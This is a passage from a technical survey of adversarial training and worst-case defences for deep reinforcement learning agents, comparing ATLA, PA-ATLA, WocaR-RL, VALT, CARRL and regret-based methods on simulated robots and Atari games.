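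The table gives scores under the strongest of the six types of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Robot | No defence | Smoothing (SA-PPO) | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
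| Half Cheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

ATLA without memory did worse than smoothing on all four robots, although the paper's text reports that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. The agent that combined a training attacker, memory and smoothing did best on all four, and on Half Cheetah it also had a much higher clean return than smoothing alone (6,157 against 3,632). Memory was of little use without a training attacker, and the agent trained that way scored −513 on Ant. The comparison has no agent with memory and smoothing but no training attacker, so it's hard to say how much the attacker contributed to the results in the last column.

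Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothing alone could not have closed the gap. On Hopper, they raised the weight of the smoothing penalty step by step, but SA-PPO never matched ATLA. At the largest weight, SA-PPO's clean return fell to 1,436.

ATLA needs more experience than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, but used 10 million steps for both methods on Ant. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) states that this kind of training generally takes twice as many interactions with the environment, because the agent and attacker each need their own, and proposes a method that avoids the second set.

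Alternating training can also be unsteady. Under the Robust SARSA attack, the Hopper agent scored 1,089 after 60% of its training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end. Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably, but *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found it important in its implementation to raise the attack budget gradually while the agent collects experience, although the attacker trains at the full budget throughout.

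### PA-ATLA: choosing the harm before the observation

Image observations make ATLA's attacker harder to train. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, updates the attacker four times per round on an image-based driving task, compared with once on five other control tasks. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, splits the attacker into two parts, a director and an actor.

The director is the part that learns. Against an agent with a fixed choice of action for each observation, it names the action $\hat a$ that it wants the agent to take. The actor then searches the neighbourhood for the observation that favours $\hat a$ most:

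$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

If the bracket is positive, the agent takes $\hat a$. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the actor instead looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target. The director receives the negated reward and learns which targets lead to the greatest total loss.

Pushing the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value does not always do the most harm. Suppose an attacker could also influence the choice between the cliff road, with a clean value of 10, and the inland road, with a clean value of 8. An attacker that always pushes for the lowest clean value sends the agent inland, where a wrong turn still yields 6. The director can learn to leave the agent on the cliff road and attack at the fork, where a wrong turn yields −100. Sun and colleagues use small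 environments like this to prove that several step-by-step attacks can miss the strongest attack.

In PA-AD, the best director paired with an actor that solves its search exactly is provably an optimal attacker. The actor used in practice takes a single gradient step, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The actor also needs access to the agent's network, which a defender has during training but an outside attacker may not. On Ant, 5 million steps of attacker training took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 with SA-RL, the attacker that ATLA uses. PA-AD cut the undefended agent's score on Ant to −2,580. On Half Cheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack, lowering the score to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

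PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training attacker. Sun and colleagues compared it with the strongest version of ATLA, which uses memory and smoothing.

| Robot | ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,529 | 1,232 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 3,450 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,058 | 4,872 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
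| Ant | 3,765 | 3,694 | 220 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA's results were the best of their time, and its training took as many steps as ATLA's. When Sun and colleagues cut training on Hopper to 2 million steps, PA-ATLA's clean return fell from 3,449 to 2,164, and its return under the PA-AD attack fell from 2,521 to 1,024.

Belaire and colleagues argue that adversary-agnostic methods need much less training. They quote 2 million training frames for the shortened PA-ATLA run on Half Cheetah and say that their own method needs less than 40% of that. In their appendix, however, they say that 200,000 frames are enough for the simulated robots but that the released models used about 2 million. Not training an attacker does reduce the training needed, but it is uncertain by how much.

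### Do these agents overfit to their attacker?

Belaire and colleagues' more serious criticism is that adversarially trained agents are robust only to the kind of attack they trained against. To support this, they tested agents with random perturbations to the observations, which should be easier to withstand than a deliberate attack. They compared PA-ATLA-PPO with two adversary-agnostic agents: WocaR-PPO, which trains on an estimate of worst-case value, and their own RAD-PPO, which minimises an approximation of regret under attack.

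| Agent | Hopper, clean | Hopper, random | Half Cheetah, clean | Half Cheetah, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 1,564 | 6,289 | 3,414 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,136 | 3,242 | 3,993 | 4,128 |
| RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 3,415 | 4,426 | 4,387 |

PA-ATLA-PPO lost about half its return on both robots, while the other two lost almost nothing. However, in an earlier random-noise test by Sun and colleagues, PA-ATLA-PPO scored 3,325 on Hopper and 6,215 on Half Cheetah. The budgets explain part of the disagreement. Belaire and colleagues allowed changes of 0.15 on both robots, which on Hopper is twice the 0.075 that PA-ATLA trained for. On Half Cheetah both groups used 0.15, so something else must account for the gap between Sun and colleagues' 6,215 and Belaire and colleagues' 3,414.

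The larger budget doesn't fully explain PA-ATLA's poor result on Hopper either. Belaire and colleagues report a training neighbourhood of 3/255, or about 0.012, yet RAD-PPO still held up at 0.15. An agent that collapses just outside its training budget is a concern because nobody can limit an attacker to that budget. But given the conflicting results on Half Cheetah, this comparison alone is weak evidence that PA-ATLA fails against unfamiliar attacks within its budget.

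Sun and colleagues' results are better evidence for the criticism. Each defence does better against its own training attacker on all four robots, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may adapt to the type of attacker it meets. ATLA's score on Ant drops from 3,765 under the attacker it trained against to 220 under PA-AD with the same attack budget.

The same results support the main reply, that a stronger training attacker gives wider protection. PA-ATLA trails ATLA by at most 243 points under SA-RL, the attack ATLA trained against, while ATLA trails PA-ATLA by at least 1,024 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA also did better than ATLA under random noise and MAD on every robot. An agent that can withstand the most damaging attacks seems to need little extra training against most others.

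A defender can also vary the attackers. RAD-CHT, a variant of Belaire and colleagues' method, trains against a mixture of increasingly sophisticated attackers. But even strong, varied attackers may miss some damaging attacks. If no training attacker learns to make the agent confuse the cliff road's mirror states, the agent never experiences the crash and keeps driving along the cliff.

### Adapting the strength of the attack to the state

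Stronger attacks are not always better for training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott and colleagues, gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent may lose nearly all the information in its observation and still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing nearly impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route earns only slightly less reward, attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take it, but if the bridge is the only way across, the attacks there must be weak enough for the agent to learn to cross.

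Schott and colleagues therefore limit the harm of an attack instead of fixing its size. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable value without an attacker, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value against the strongest permitted attacker, and $Q_\xi$ the best achievable value under attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving at a state and action if

$$Q_\xi(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

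With $\alpha=1$ the attack is not allowed to do lasting harm, and with $\alpha=0$ it can do anything the budget allows. The cliff road has a clean value of 10 and a worst-case value of −45, so $\alpha=0.6$ sets a floor of −12. The inland road has values of 8 and 7, so its floor is 7.6, and the agent still has good reason to go inland. In general, if attacks push values down to their floors, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in clean value. Here the gain is 52, which exceeds the threshold of 3.

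However, the permitted attacks must not be too strong. If the strongest one can reduce every action's value to the same minimum $R_{\min}$, the floor becomes $\alpha Q_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\min}$, which ranks actions in the same order as the clean values. The agent may learn to recover from misleading observations, but the floor gives it no incentive to change its route.

Schott and colleagues compared their method with robust value iteration, which plans for the worst case at every step. They used a small grid in which the attacks altered the dynamics, not the observations. Robust value iteration produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

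A deep agent cannot compute these values exactly, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A standard gradient attack supplies the direction of the change, and a learned critic $Q(s,\eta)$ predicts the return if the attacker uses strength $\eta$ now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. A separate critic, trained for constant strengths, estimates the clean and worst-case values that set the floor. The program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the floor. It then draws the actual strength at random, with a 99% chance of staying at or below that limit, so the critics also train on some stronger attacks. All these estimates refer to a slightly older copy of the agent because the best policy against each attack is unknown, so training aims for the floor but does not guarantee it.

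The experiments used Half Cheetah, with three training runs per setting. Each agent trained normally for 20 million steps and then under attack for 30 million. ATLA used only 5 million steps, but with a different learning algorithm. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The strongest attack used to set the floor had a size of 0.3, measured as Euclidean distance over all sensor readings. Occasional training attacks went up to 0.5.

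Agents trained at one constant attack strength did well near that strength and worse elsewhere. Agents trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random did well over a wider range. Under the main gradient attack, the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ scored higher than both kinds of agent at every strength tested up to 0.2, and it also kept more of its clean return. Under another gradient attack and under random noise, specialised agents sometimes scored slightly higher than it did at particular strengths, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

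Adapting the attack's strength thus reduces overfitting to one strength. It is unclear whether it also reduces overfitting to one type of attack, because Schott and colleagues did not test their agents against a learned attacker such as SA-RL or PA-AD.

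## Optimising the worst-case value

A learned attacker lets the agent experience damage directly, but training the attacker takes a lot of computation, and the agent learns only about the attacks the attacker finds. A defender can instead calculate the worst-case value. This requires knowing which actions an attacker could trigger in each state and how much return would follow from each. Convex relaxation can narrow down the actions by bounding the network's output over a neighbourhood of the observation. The defender can estimate the returns from unattacked episodes.

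### The best guaranteed action at one step

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to one decision at a time. Their method, CARRL, leaves training alone and changes how a finished DQN picks its actions. When the agent observes $\hat s$, the true state must lie somewhere in the neighbourhood $B(\hat s)$. CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over that neighbourhood and takes the action with the highest bound:

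$$a_{\text{CARRL}}=\arg\max_a\,\underline{Q}(\hat s,a),\qquad \underline{Q}(\hat s,a)\le\min_{s\in B(\hat s)}Q(s,a)$$

The method also gives a certificate, an upper limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value. It is valid only if the network has learned the correct Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume.

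In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an attack with a budget of 0.075 cut an ordinary DQN's score from 200 to 105. CARRL restored the full 200 when it assumed a budget of 0.1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a preliminary version of the work, reports a partial recovery under random noise, from 141 to 180. In Pong, the attacker shifted the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL considered every possible true position of the ball and did best when its assumed budget roughly matched the attacker's.

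The third test was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting another agent, whose position the attacker falsified. Larger assumed budgets led to fewer collisions, but above about 0.2 metres the reward fell sharply. At 2 metres the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with correct observations. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to loose bounds. In one case, the lowest Q-value they could find for an action was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16. Cautious moves also took the vehicle into situations unlike those in its training, so its Q-values there were unreliable.

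The four-option example shows a different limitation. No attack is possible when the agent chooses its road, so CARRL compares the ordinary Q-values of 10, 8 and 7 and picks the cliff road. At that road's fork, the true state could be either of the two mirror images, so both turns have a lower bound of −100. If there were a lay-by worth 3 in both states, CARRL would stop there, while an ordinary DQN would act on its observation and turn. Without a lay-by, no action at the fork is safe. The certificate would correctly show a possible loss of 110, but only after the agent had taken the cliff road.

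Like RADIAL, CARRL uses ordinary Q-values, which are calculated as if every later observation will be correct. It therefore protects the current decision but does not account for attacks on future ones. Everett and colleagues leave defence against an attacker who plans ahead as an open question.

### Carrying the worst case through the episode

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, extend the worst case to all later steps. In their example, an agent walks home past some rocks and a bomb. Two routes are safe when there is no attack. One passes close to the bomb, where even a slight change of action can be disastrous, so smoothing the policy may not be enough. The other stays well away from the bomb. Their method, WocaR-RL ("worst-case-aware robust" reinforcement learning), uses a training objective intended to favour the second route.

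The first step is to find the actions that an attacker could make the agent take. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one definite action for each observation, these are

$$A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{ for some }\hat s\in B(s)\}$$

WocaR-RL then uses this set to define an update rule, the worst-attack Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

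Standard Q-learning uses the value of the best available action in the next state $s'$, while the worst-case operator uses the value of the worst action an attacker could trigger there. It takes the minimum over actions instead of observations, which is far easier to compute when the observations are images.

Liang and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two Q-functions closer together. Suppose two Q-functions differ by at most $d$. The operator adds the same reward to both, so the rewards cancel in the difference. The minima of the two Q-functions over the same set of actions differ by at most $d$, and discounting shrinks this to $\gamma d$. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single fixed point, whatever the starting estimates.

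That fixed point is the policy's worst-case Q-function, $Q^{\text{wc}}_\pi$, which gives the return when the agent takes action $a$ now and the most damaging attacker within the budget controls every later observation. The fixed point equals this worst-case return because the attacker can trigger any action in $A_{\text{adv}}$ in every state, and its choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the next.

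For the cliff road, the set at the fork contains both turns, worth 10 and −100. The operator passes the minimum, −100, back to the choice of road. In the same way, the inland road gets 6, the fenced road gets 7, and staying at home gets 0. The danger at the fork now affects the choice of road, when the agent can still avoid it.

### A critic that learns from clean episodes

For larger tasks, WocaR-RL trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to estimate $Q^{\text{wc}}_\pi$. Each step of ordinary experience provides a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. The critic learns to predict

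$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{a\in\hat A_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1},\pi)}Q^{\text{wc}}(s_{t+1},a)$$

where $\hat A_{\text{adv}}$ is an estimate of the set of triggerable actions. The attack in this calculation is hypothetical, so the agent never has to act on a false observation. Old data remain usable as the policy changes, because an attack on the observation doesn't affect what a given action does in a given true state. Only the set of triggerable actions needs recalculating.

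The critic still needs data on the outcomes of wrong actions. If the agent never takes the wrong turn at the cliff in its clean episodes, the data contain no crash, and the critic has to extrapolate from other states. Random exploration makes such mistakes more likely to appear in the data but doesn't guarantee that they will. A learned attacker can likewise miss harmful mistakes that never occur during its training.

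Convex relaxation also makes the critic pessimistic. With discrete actions, WocaR-RL counts an action as triggerable if its highest possible score exceeds the lowest possible score of every other action. Suppose that, over the neighbourhood, one action's score ranges from 5 to 7 and another's from 3 to 5.5. The second action counts as triggerable because 5.5 is greater than 5, but there may be no observation at which it scores higher than the first. With continuous actions, the method bounds each component of the action separately. An attacker might be able to make a robot overextend either of two joints but not both at once, yet the bounds would allow both.

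The estimated set therefore contains every action the attacker can trigger and perhaps some that it can't. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so the operator's fixed point is a lower bound on the worst-case value. Small errors can accumulate. If the extra actions lower the minimum by at most $\delta$ in any state, the final estimate can be too low by up to $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$. Liang and colleagues suggest improving the method with tighter relaxations.

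### Training the policy on both values

WocaR-RL adds two terms to the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ of an existing algorithm:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The worst-case term rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high worst-case value. Over $N$ sampled states, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\text{wc}}(s_t,a)$$

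The worst-case term mainly affects the choice of road. It favours the fenced road, while the ordinary loss favours the cliff road. At the fork on the cliff road, both terms favour the correct turn, because $Q^{\text{wc}}$ assumes that the first action is the one the agent intended.

The other term is a smoothing penalty that gives more weight to important states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\frac1N\sum_t w(s_t)\max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)}\text{Dist}\big(\pi(s_t),\pi(\hat s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

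Here, Dist is a measure, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The weight $w(s)$ is the gap in value between the best and worst actions. As with RADIAL's weights, the cliff's fork gets the most protection and the fenced fork gets none. In Pong, the frame with the highest weight shows the ball close to the agent's paddle.

Smoothing also moves the worst-case value closer to the clean value, because the attacker can trigger fewer actions when the policy reacts less to small changes in its input. The loss can therefore improve an agent's robustness either by changing its route or by making it harder to fool, and a higher score under attack does not show which of these happened.

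WocaR-PPO, the version for robots, adds $\kappa_{\text{wst}}Q^{\text{wc}}$ to PPO's estimate of each action's advantage. PPO has no ordinary Q-function, so this version calculates a state's importance as its clean value minus its lowest worst-case Q-value. Early in training, a large attack budget and a heavy worst-case weight could make the agent too pessimistic to learn the task. Liang and colleagues therefore raise both gradually, and the weight ends at 0.8 on three robots and 0.5 on Ant.

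WocaR-DQN uses three main Q-networks, one to estimate clean values, one to estimate worst-case values, and one to choose actions. The third network's target for an action is the reward plus the highest weighted mixture of clean and worst-case value in the next state. According to the paper's text, the worst-case weight stays at zero for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5 over the next 4 million. The published pseudocode applies this weight to the clean value instead, which would make early training rely entirely on the worst case.

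### Results in 2022

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO under random noise, MAD, Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD. The attacked scores below are each agent's lowest across those five tests.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO, clean | WocaR-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, attacked | RADIAL-PPO, attacked | PA-ATLA-PPO, attacked | WocaR-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 7,117 | 6,032 | 2,512 | 2,674 | 3,840 | 4,269 |
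| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,616 | 856 | 1,439 | 1,529 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,156 | 1,042 | 1,395 | 2,248 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,596 | −1,296 | 1,544 | 2,986 | 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO had the best attacked score on every robot. Its lead over PA-ATLA-PPO ranged from 6% on Ant to 56% on Hopper. WocaR-PPO's clean return was 15% below that of ordinary PPO on Half Cheetah and slightly lower on Walker2d and Ant, but higher on Hopper. Other methods sometimes did better than WocaR-PPO under individual attacks. For example, PA-ATLA-PPO scored higher under MAD on Half Cheetah and Ant.

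WocaR-PPO also trained faster than PA-ATLA-PPO. On Hopper, it took 2.3 hours for 2 million steps, while PA-ATLA-PPO took 5.2 hours for 5 million. On Ant, WocaR-PPO took 8.7 hours for 7.5 million steps, and PA-ATLA-PPO took 12.3 hours for 10 million. When Liang and colleagues limited both methods to 7.5 million steps on Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO's lowest score under attack was 1,765, compared with 3,164 for WocaR-PPO. For continuous actions, finding the worst action in the estimated set requires 50 steps of gradient descent, which took 18% of the training time.

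The Walker2d agents also learned different ways of moving. PA-ATLA-PPO hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect was a sign of overfitting to its attacker. WocaR-PPO lowered its body. A lower posture plausibly makes a wrong movement less likely to end in a fall, so this is the most direct sign in the paper that the objective led the agent to safer states. However, the evidence consists of recorded episodes, and Liang and colleagues did not measure how often attacks changed the agent's action or how much each change reduced its return.

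On Atari games, they compared WocaR-DQN with two smoothed agents under PA-AD at a budget of 3/255.

| Game | WocaR-DQN, clean | SA-DQN, attacked | RADIAL-DQN, attacked | WocaR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 31.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Bank Heist | 1,220 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| Road Runner | 44,156 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN did best in all four games, but it still lost 81% of its clean score in Road Runner and 61% in Freeway. Scores in Road Runner varied a lot between episodes, so WocaR-DQN's lead over SA-DQN there is uncertain. At the smaller budget of 1/255, the two methods scored much closer together in Road Runner, with 38,954 for WocaR-DQN and 38,432 for SA-DQN. Training WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours, roughly as long as RADIAL-DQN and half as long as SA-DQN.

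Liang and colleagues also examined the three parts of the method separately. During training on Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates rose and fell with the actual return under PA-AD. Because training rescales the rewards, the comparison can't show how far the estimates fell below the true worst-case value. Removing the importance weights made WocaR-PPO less robust on all four robots, and adding them to SA-PPO made it more robust. Removing the smoothing penalty also hurt WocaR-PPO, but it still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA, which both kept their own smoothing. Liang and colleagues conclude that the worst-case objective contributed most of the gain. Their result does suggest that the objective can provide much of the gain without smoothing, but they did not report how much of the gain came from fewer successful attacks and how much from less damaging ones.

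### One critic for the agent and the attacker

PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, whereas off-policy algorithms store it and reuse it many times, so they need fewer environment steps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* combines a worst-case objective with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

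The paper first tested adding WocaR-RL's critic to SAC. Training began well but collapsed on all four robots as the attack budget grew. According to the paper, this probably happened because policy updates never used attacked observations. The policy therefore did not learn to act well on them, and the worst-case estimates kept falling.

The paper's own method, virtual alternative training (VALT), includes an attacker in both the value estimate and the policy update. It needs neither a separate value function for the attacker nor ATLA's extra interactions with the environment, because the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker shows $\hat s$, the value of that choice to the attacker is

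$$Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\hat s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[-Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the agent's own Q-function under attack. The agent's critic can thus evaluate every attack, and the same stored experience can train both sides. To update the policy, VALT shows it a false observation and judges its action in the true state.

VALT comes in two versions, which choose the false observation differently. VALT-SOFT trains a network to approximate the distribution

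$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha\big)$$

Here, $p$ is uniform random noise within the budget, and $V(s,\hat s)$ is the value of being in $s$ while acting on $\hat s$. The attacker nearly always shows the most damaging observation when $\alpha$ is small, and shows almost random noise when $\alpha$ is large. VALT-EPS uses two gradient steps to search for the most damaging observation, without needing an attacker network. It shows that observation with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 during training, and otherwise shows random noise.

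VALT collects some of its experience while the agent acts on perturbed observations, so it is not adversary-agnostic in the sense used for WocaR-RL. VALT-EPS perturbs the observations with random noise, because searching for an attack at every step would be too slow, while VALT-SOFT uses its attacker network.

The next table shows each agent's lowest score across all the attacks in the paper. The last column gives the best result from any agent based on PPO.

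| Robot | Ordinary SAC | Smoothed SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Best PPO-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 3,504 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 3,791 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 3,196 |

VALT needed between 0.5 and 3 million steps, depending on the robot, while the PPO-based agents needed between 2 and 20 million. VALT clearly improved on smoothed SAC on Half Cheetah and Ant. On Hopper, ordinary SAC was already robust, and on Walker2d, smoothing alone did best. The robustness gained on Half Cheetah came with a much lower clean return, 6,027 for VALT-EPS compared with 10,985 for ordinary SAC. On three of the four robots, WocaR-PPO did much worse in these tests than in its original ones.

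### How much weight should the worst case get?

A maximin agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case value and ignores everything else. The usual complaint is that this makes it too cautious. WocaR-RL partly answers the complaint by mixing the two values. If the worst case has weight $w$ and the clean value has weight $1-w$, the four options have these values:

| Option | Clean value | Worst-case value | Mixed value |
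|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road | 10 | −100 | 10 − 110w |
| Inland road | 8 | 6 | 8 − 2w |
| Fenced road | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent takes the fenced road. Under the mixed objective, the agent takes the cliff road when $w$ is below 1/54, the inland road when $w$ is between 1/54 and 1/2, and the fenced road when $w$ is higher. The original example has the same thresholds for $p$, the probability of a successful attack, so with a single fork, choosing $w$ amounts to guessing how often attacks will succeed.

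WocaR-PPO gives the clean advantage a weight of 1 and the worst-case value a weight of $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$, so $w=\kappa_{\text{wst}}/(1+\kappa_{\text{wst}})$ if both are on the same scale. The final $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ settings of 0.8 and 0.5 then correspond to $w=0.44$ and $w=0.33$, and the agent would choose the inland road under either setting. These values of $w$ are high as probabilities of a real attack. If attacks succeeded on only 1% of trips, the agent would earn an average of 8.9 on the cliff road and 7.98 on the inland road, so it would lose 0.92 per trip by choosing the inland road.

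Still, the possible losses are very unequal. Taking the inland road when there is no attacker loses 2 compared with the cliff road, while taking the cliff road when every attack succeeds loses 106 compared with the inland road. A defender who doesn't know how often attacks will succeed has good reason to be cautious.

With more than one decision, the mixed objective can overstate the danger. The clean value is calculated with no attacks, and the worst-case value with an attack whenever one would help the attacker. Suppose a crash requires two successive wrong actions. If attacks succeed independently with probability $w$ at each step, the chance of a crash is $w^2$, but the mixed objective gives the crash a weight of $w$, which is ten times too high when $w=0.1$. The mixed objective better fits an attacker who either attacks throughout an episode or doesn't attack at all.

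Adjusting $w$ also cannot fix a bad estimate of the worst case. If the two states at the cliff's fork looked so different that no attack within the budget could make the agent mistake one for the other, the road's true worst-case value would be 10. But if loose bounds still implied that an attack could cause the wrong turn, the critic's estimate would be −100, and any $w$ above 1/54 would send the agent inland for no benefit. Assuming a larger budget than the attacker really has produces the same effect, as CARRL's runaway vehicle shows.

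Experiments confirm that too much pessimism can reduce both clean performance and robustness, though the amount varies between tasks. Liang and colleagues trained agents with 40 values of $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ on each of three robots and found that higher returns under attack came with lower clean returns. VALT-SOFT failed to learn Ant properly when all its experience came from attacked observations, so the paper used an equal mix of attacked and clean ones. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that risk-averse training generally improves the guaranteed result under attack, but that excessive risk aversion worsens it.

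The objection that the agent is too cautious is most serious when it has no moderately safe option. If the only choices are the cliff road and staying at home, the maximin agent stays at home, and so does the mixed agent whenever $w$ exceeds 1/11. Both of WocaR-PPO's final values of $w$ are well above that. Such an agent would never make the trip, even if only one attack in a hundred succeeded. Belaire and colleagues instead use regret under attack, which measures how much value an attack removes rather than how much is left.

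## Minimising regret under attack

An agent that minimises regret under attack chooses behaviour whose outcome changes little when its observations are false. Belaire and colleagues give the example of a car that stays far enough from other vehicles that an error in its distance sensor does not matter. Their method, Regret-based Adversarial Defense (RAD), aims to make successful attacks less damaging without making the agent as cautious as maximin does.

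### The minimax-regret policy

Suppose the attacker $\nu$ shows the agent $z$ when the true state is $s$. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one definite action for each observation, Belaire and colleagues define regret as

$$\delta_{\pi,\nu}(z)=V_\pi(z)-V_{\pi,\nu}(z)$$

Here $V_\pi(z)$ is the clean value the agent would get if $z$ were the true state, and $V_{\pi,\nu}(z)$ is what it gets from the true state $s$ while the attacker goes on falsifying its observations. The minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret that any attacker can cause, starting from the first observation $z_0$:

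$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_\pi\max_\nu\ \delta_{\pi,\nu}(z_0)$$

Both values start from the observation because the agent sees nothing else. As a result, the definition can assign regret to a harmless attack. Suppose every action earns a reward of 5 in one state and 3 in a neighbouring state. An attacker who shows the first state in place of the second can't lower the reward, yet the definition gives a regret of 2. This problem doesn't arise at the start of an episode if the attacker leaves the first observation unchanged, since $z_0$ is then the true state. In the calculations below, exact regret means the clean value of the true starting state minus its worst-case value.

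### What regret alone would choose

The four-option example gives these regrets:

| Option | Clean value | Worst-case value | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road | 10 | −100 | 110 |
| Inland road | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fenced road | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fenced road and staying at home have the same regret because an attack doesn't reduce the reward from either, even though the fenced road gives a reward of 7 and staying at home gives none.

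Minimising exact regret alone never gives a better clean value than maximin. Let policy $X$ have the lowest regret and policy $Y$ the highest worst-case value, and write $C$ for clean value and $W$ for worst-case value. Then $W_X\le W_Y$ and $C_X-W_X\le C_Y-W_Y$. Rearranging the second inequality gives $C_X\le C_Y-(W_Y-W_X)\le C_Y$. The regret minimiser therefore does no better than the maximin policy with or without an attacker, and it may do worse in both.

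Decision theorists usually regard minimax regret as less cautious than maximin, but they usually define regret differently, as an option's shortfall from the best option available in the same circumstances. Without an attack, the cliff road is best, and the four options fall short of it by 0, 2, 3 and 10. If every attack succeeds, the fenced road is best, and the shortfalls are 107, 1, 0 and 7. The inland road has the smallest maximum shortfall, 2, so minimax regret in this sense picks a sensible compromise. Belaire and colleagues compare a policy only with itself, so a policy that always earns nothing has zero regret.

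Regret under attack therefore has to be combined with value. If $w$ is the weight on the worst case, then

$$(1-w)\,V_{\text{clean}}+w\,V_{\text{worst}}=V_{\text{clean}}-w\,\big(V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

The left side is the mixture of clean and worst-case value from the previous section. The right side is clean value minus $w$ times exact regret. The two objectives are the same, so they rank every policy identically, and the preferred policy changes roads at the same values of $w$. Any advantage of a regret method over a worst-case method with the same weight must come from how the two methods approximate the objective.

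### Three obstacles to minimising exact regret

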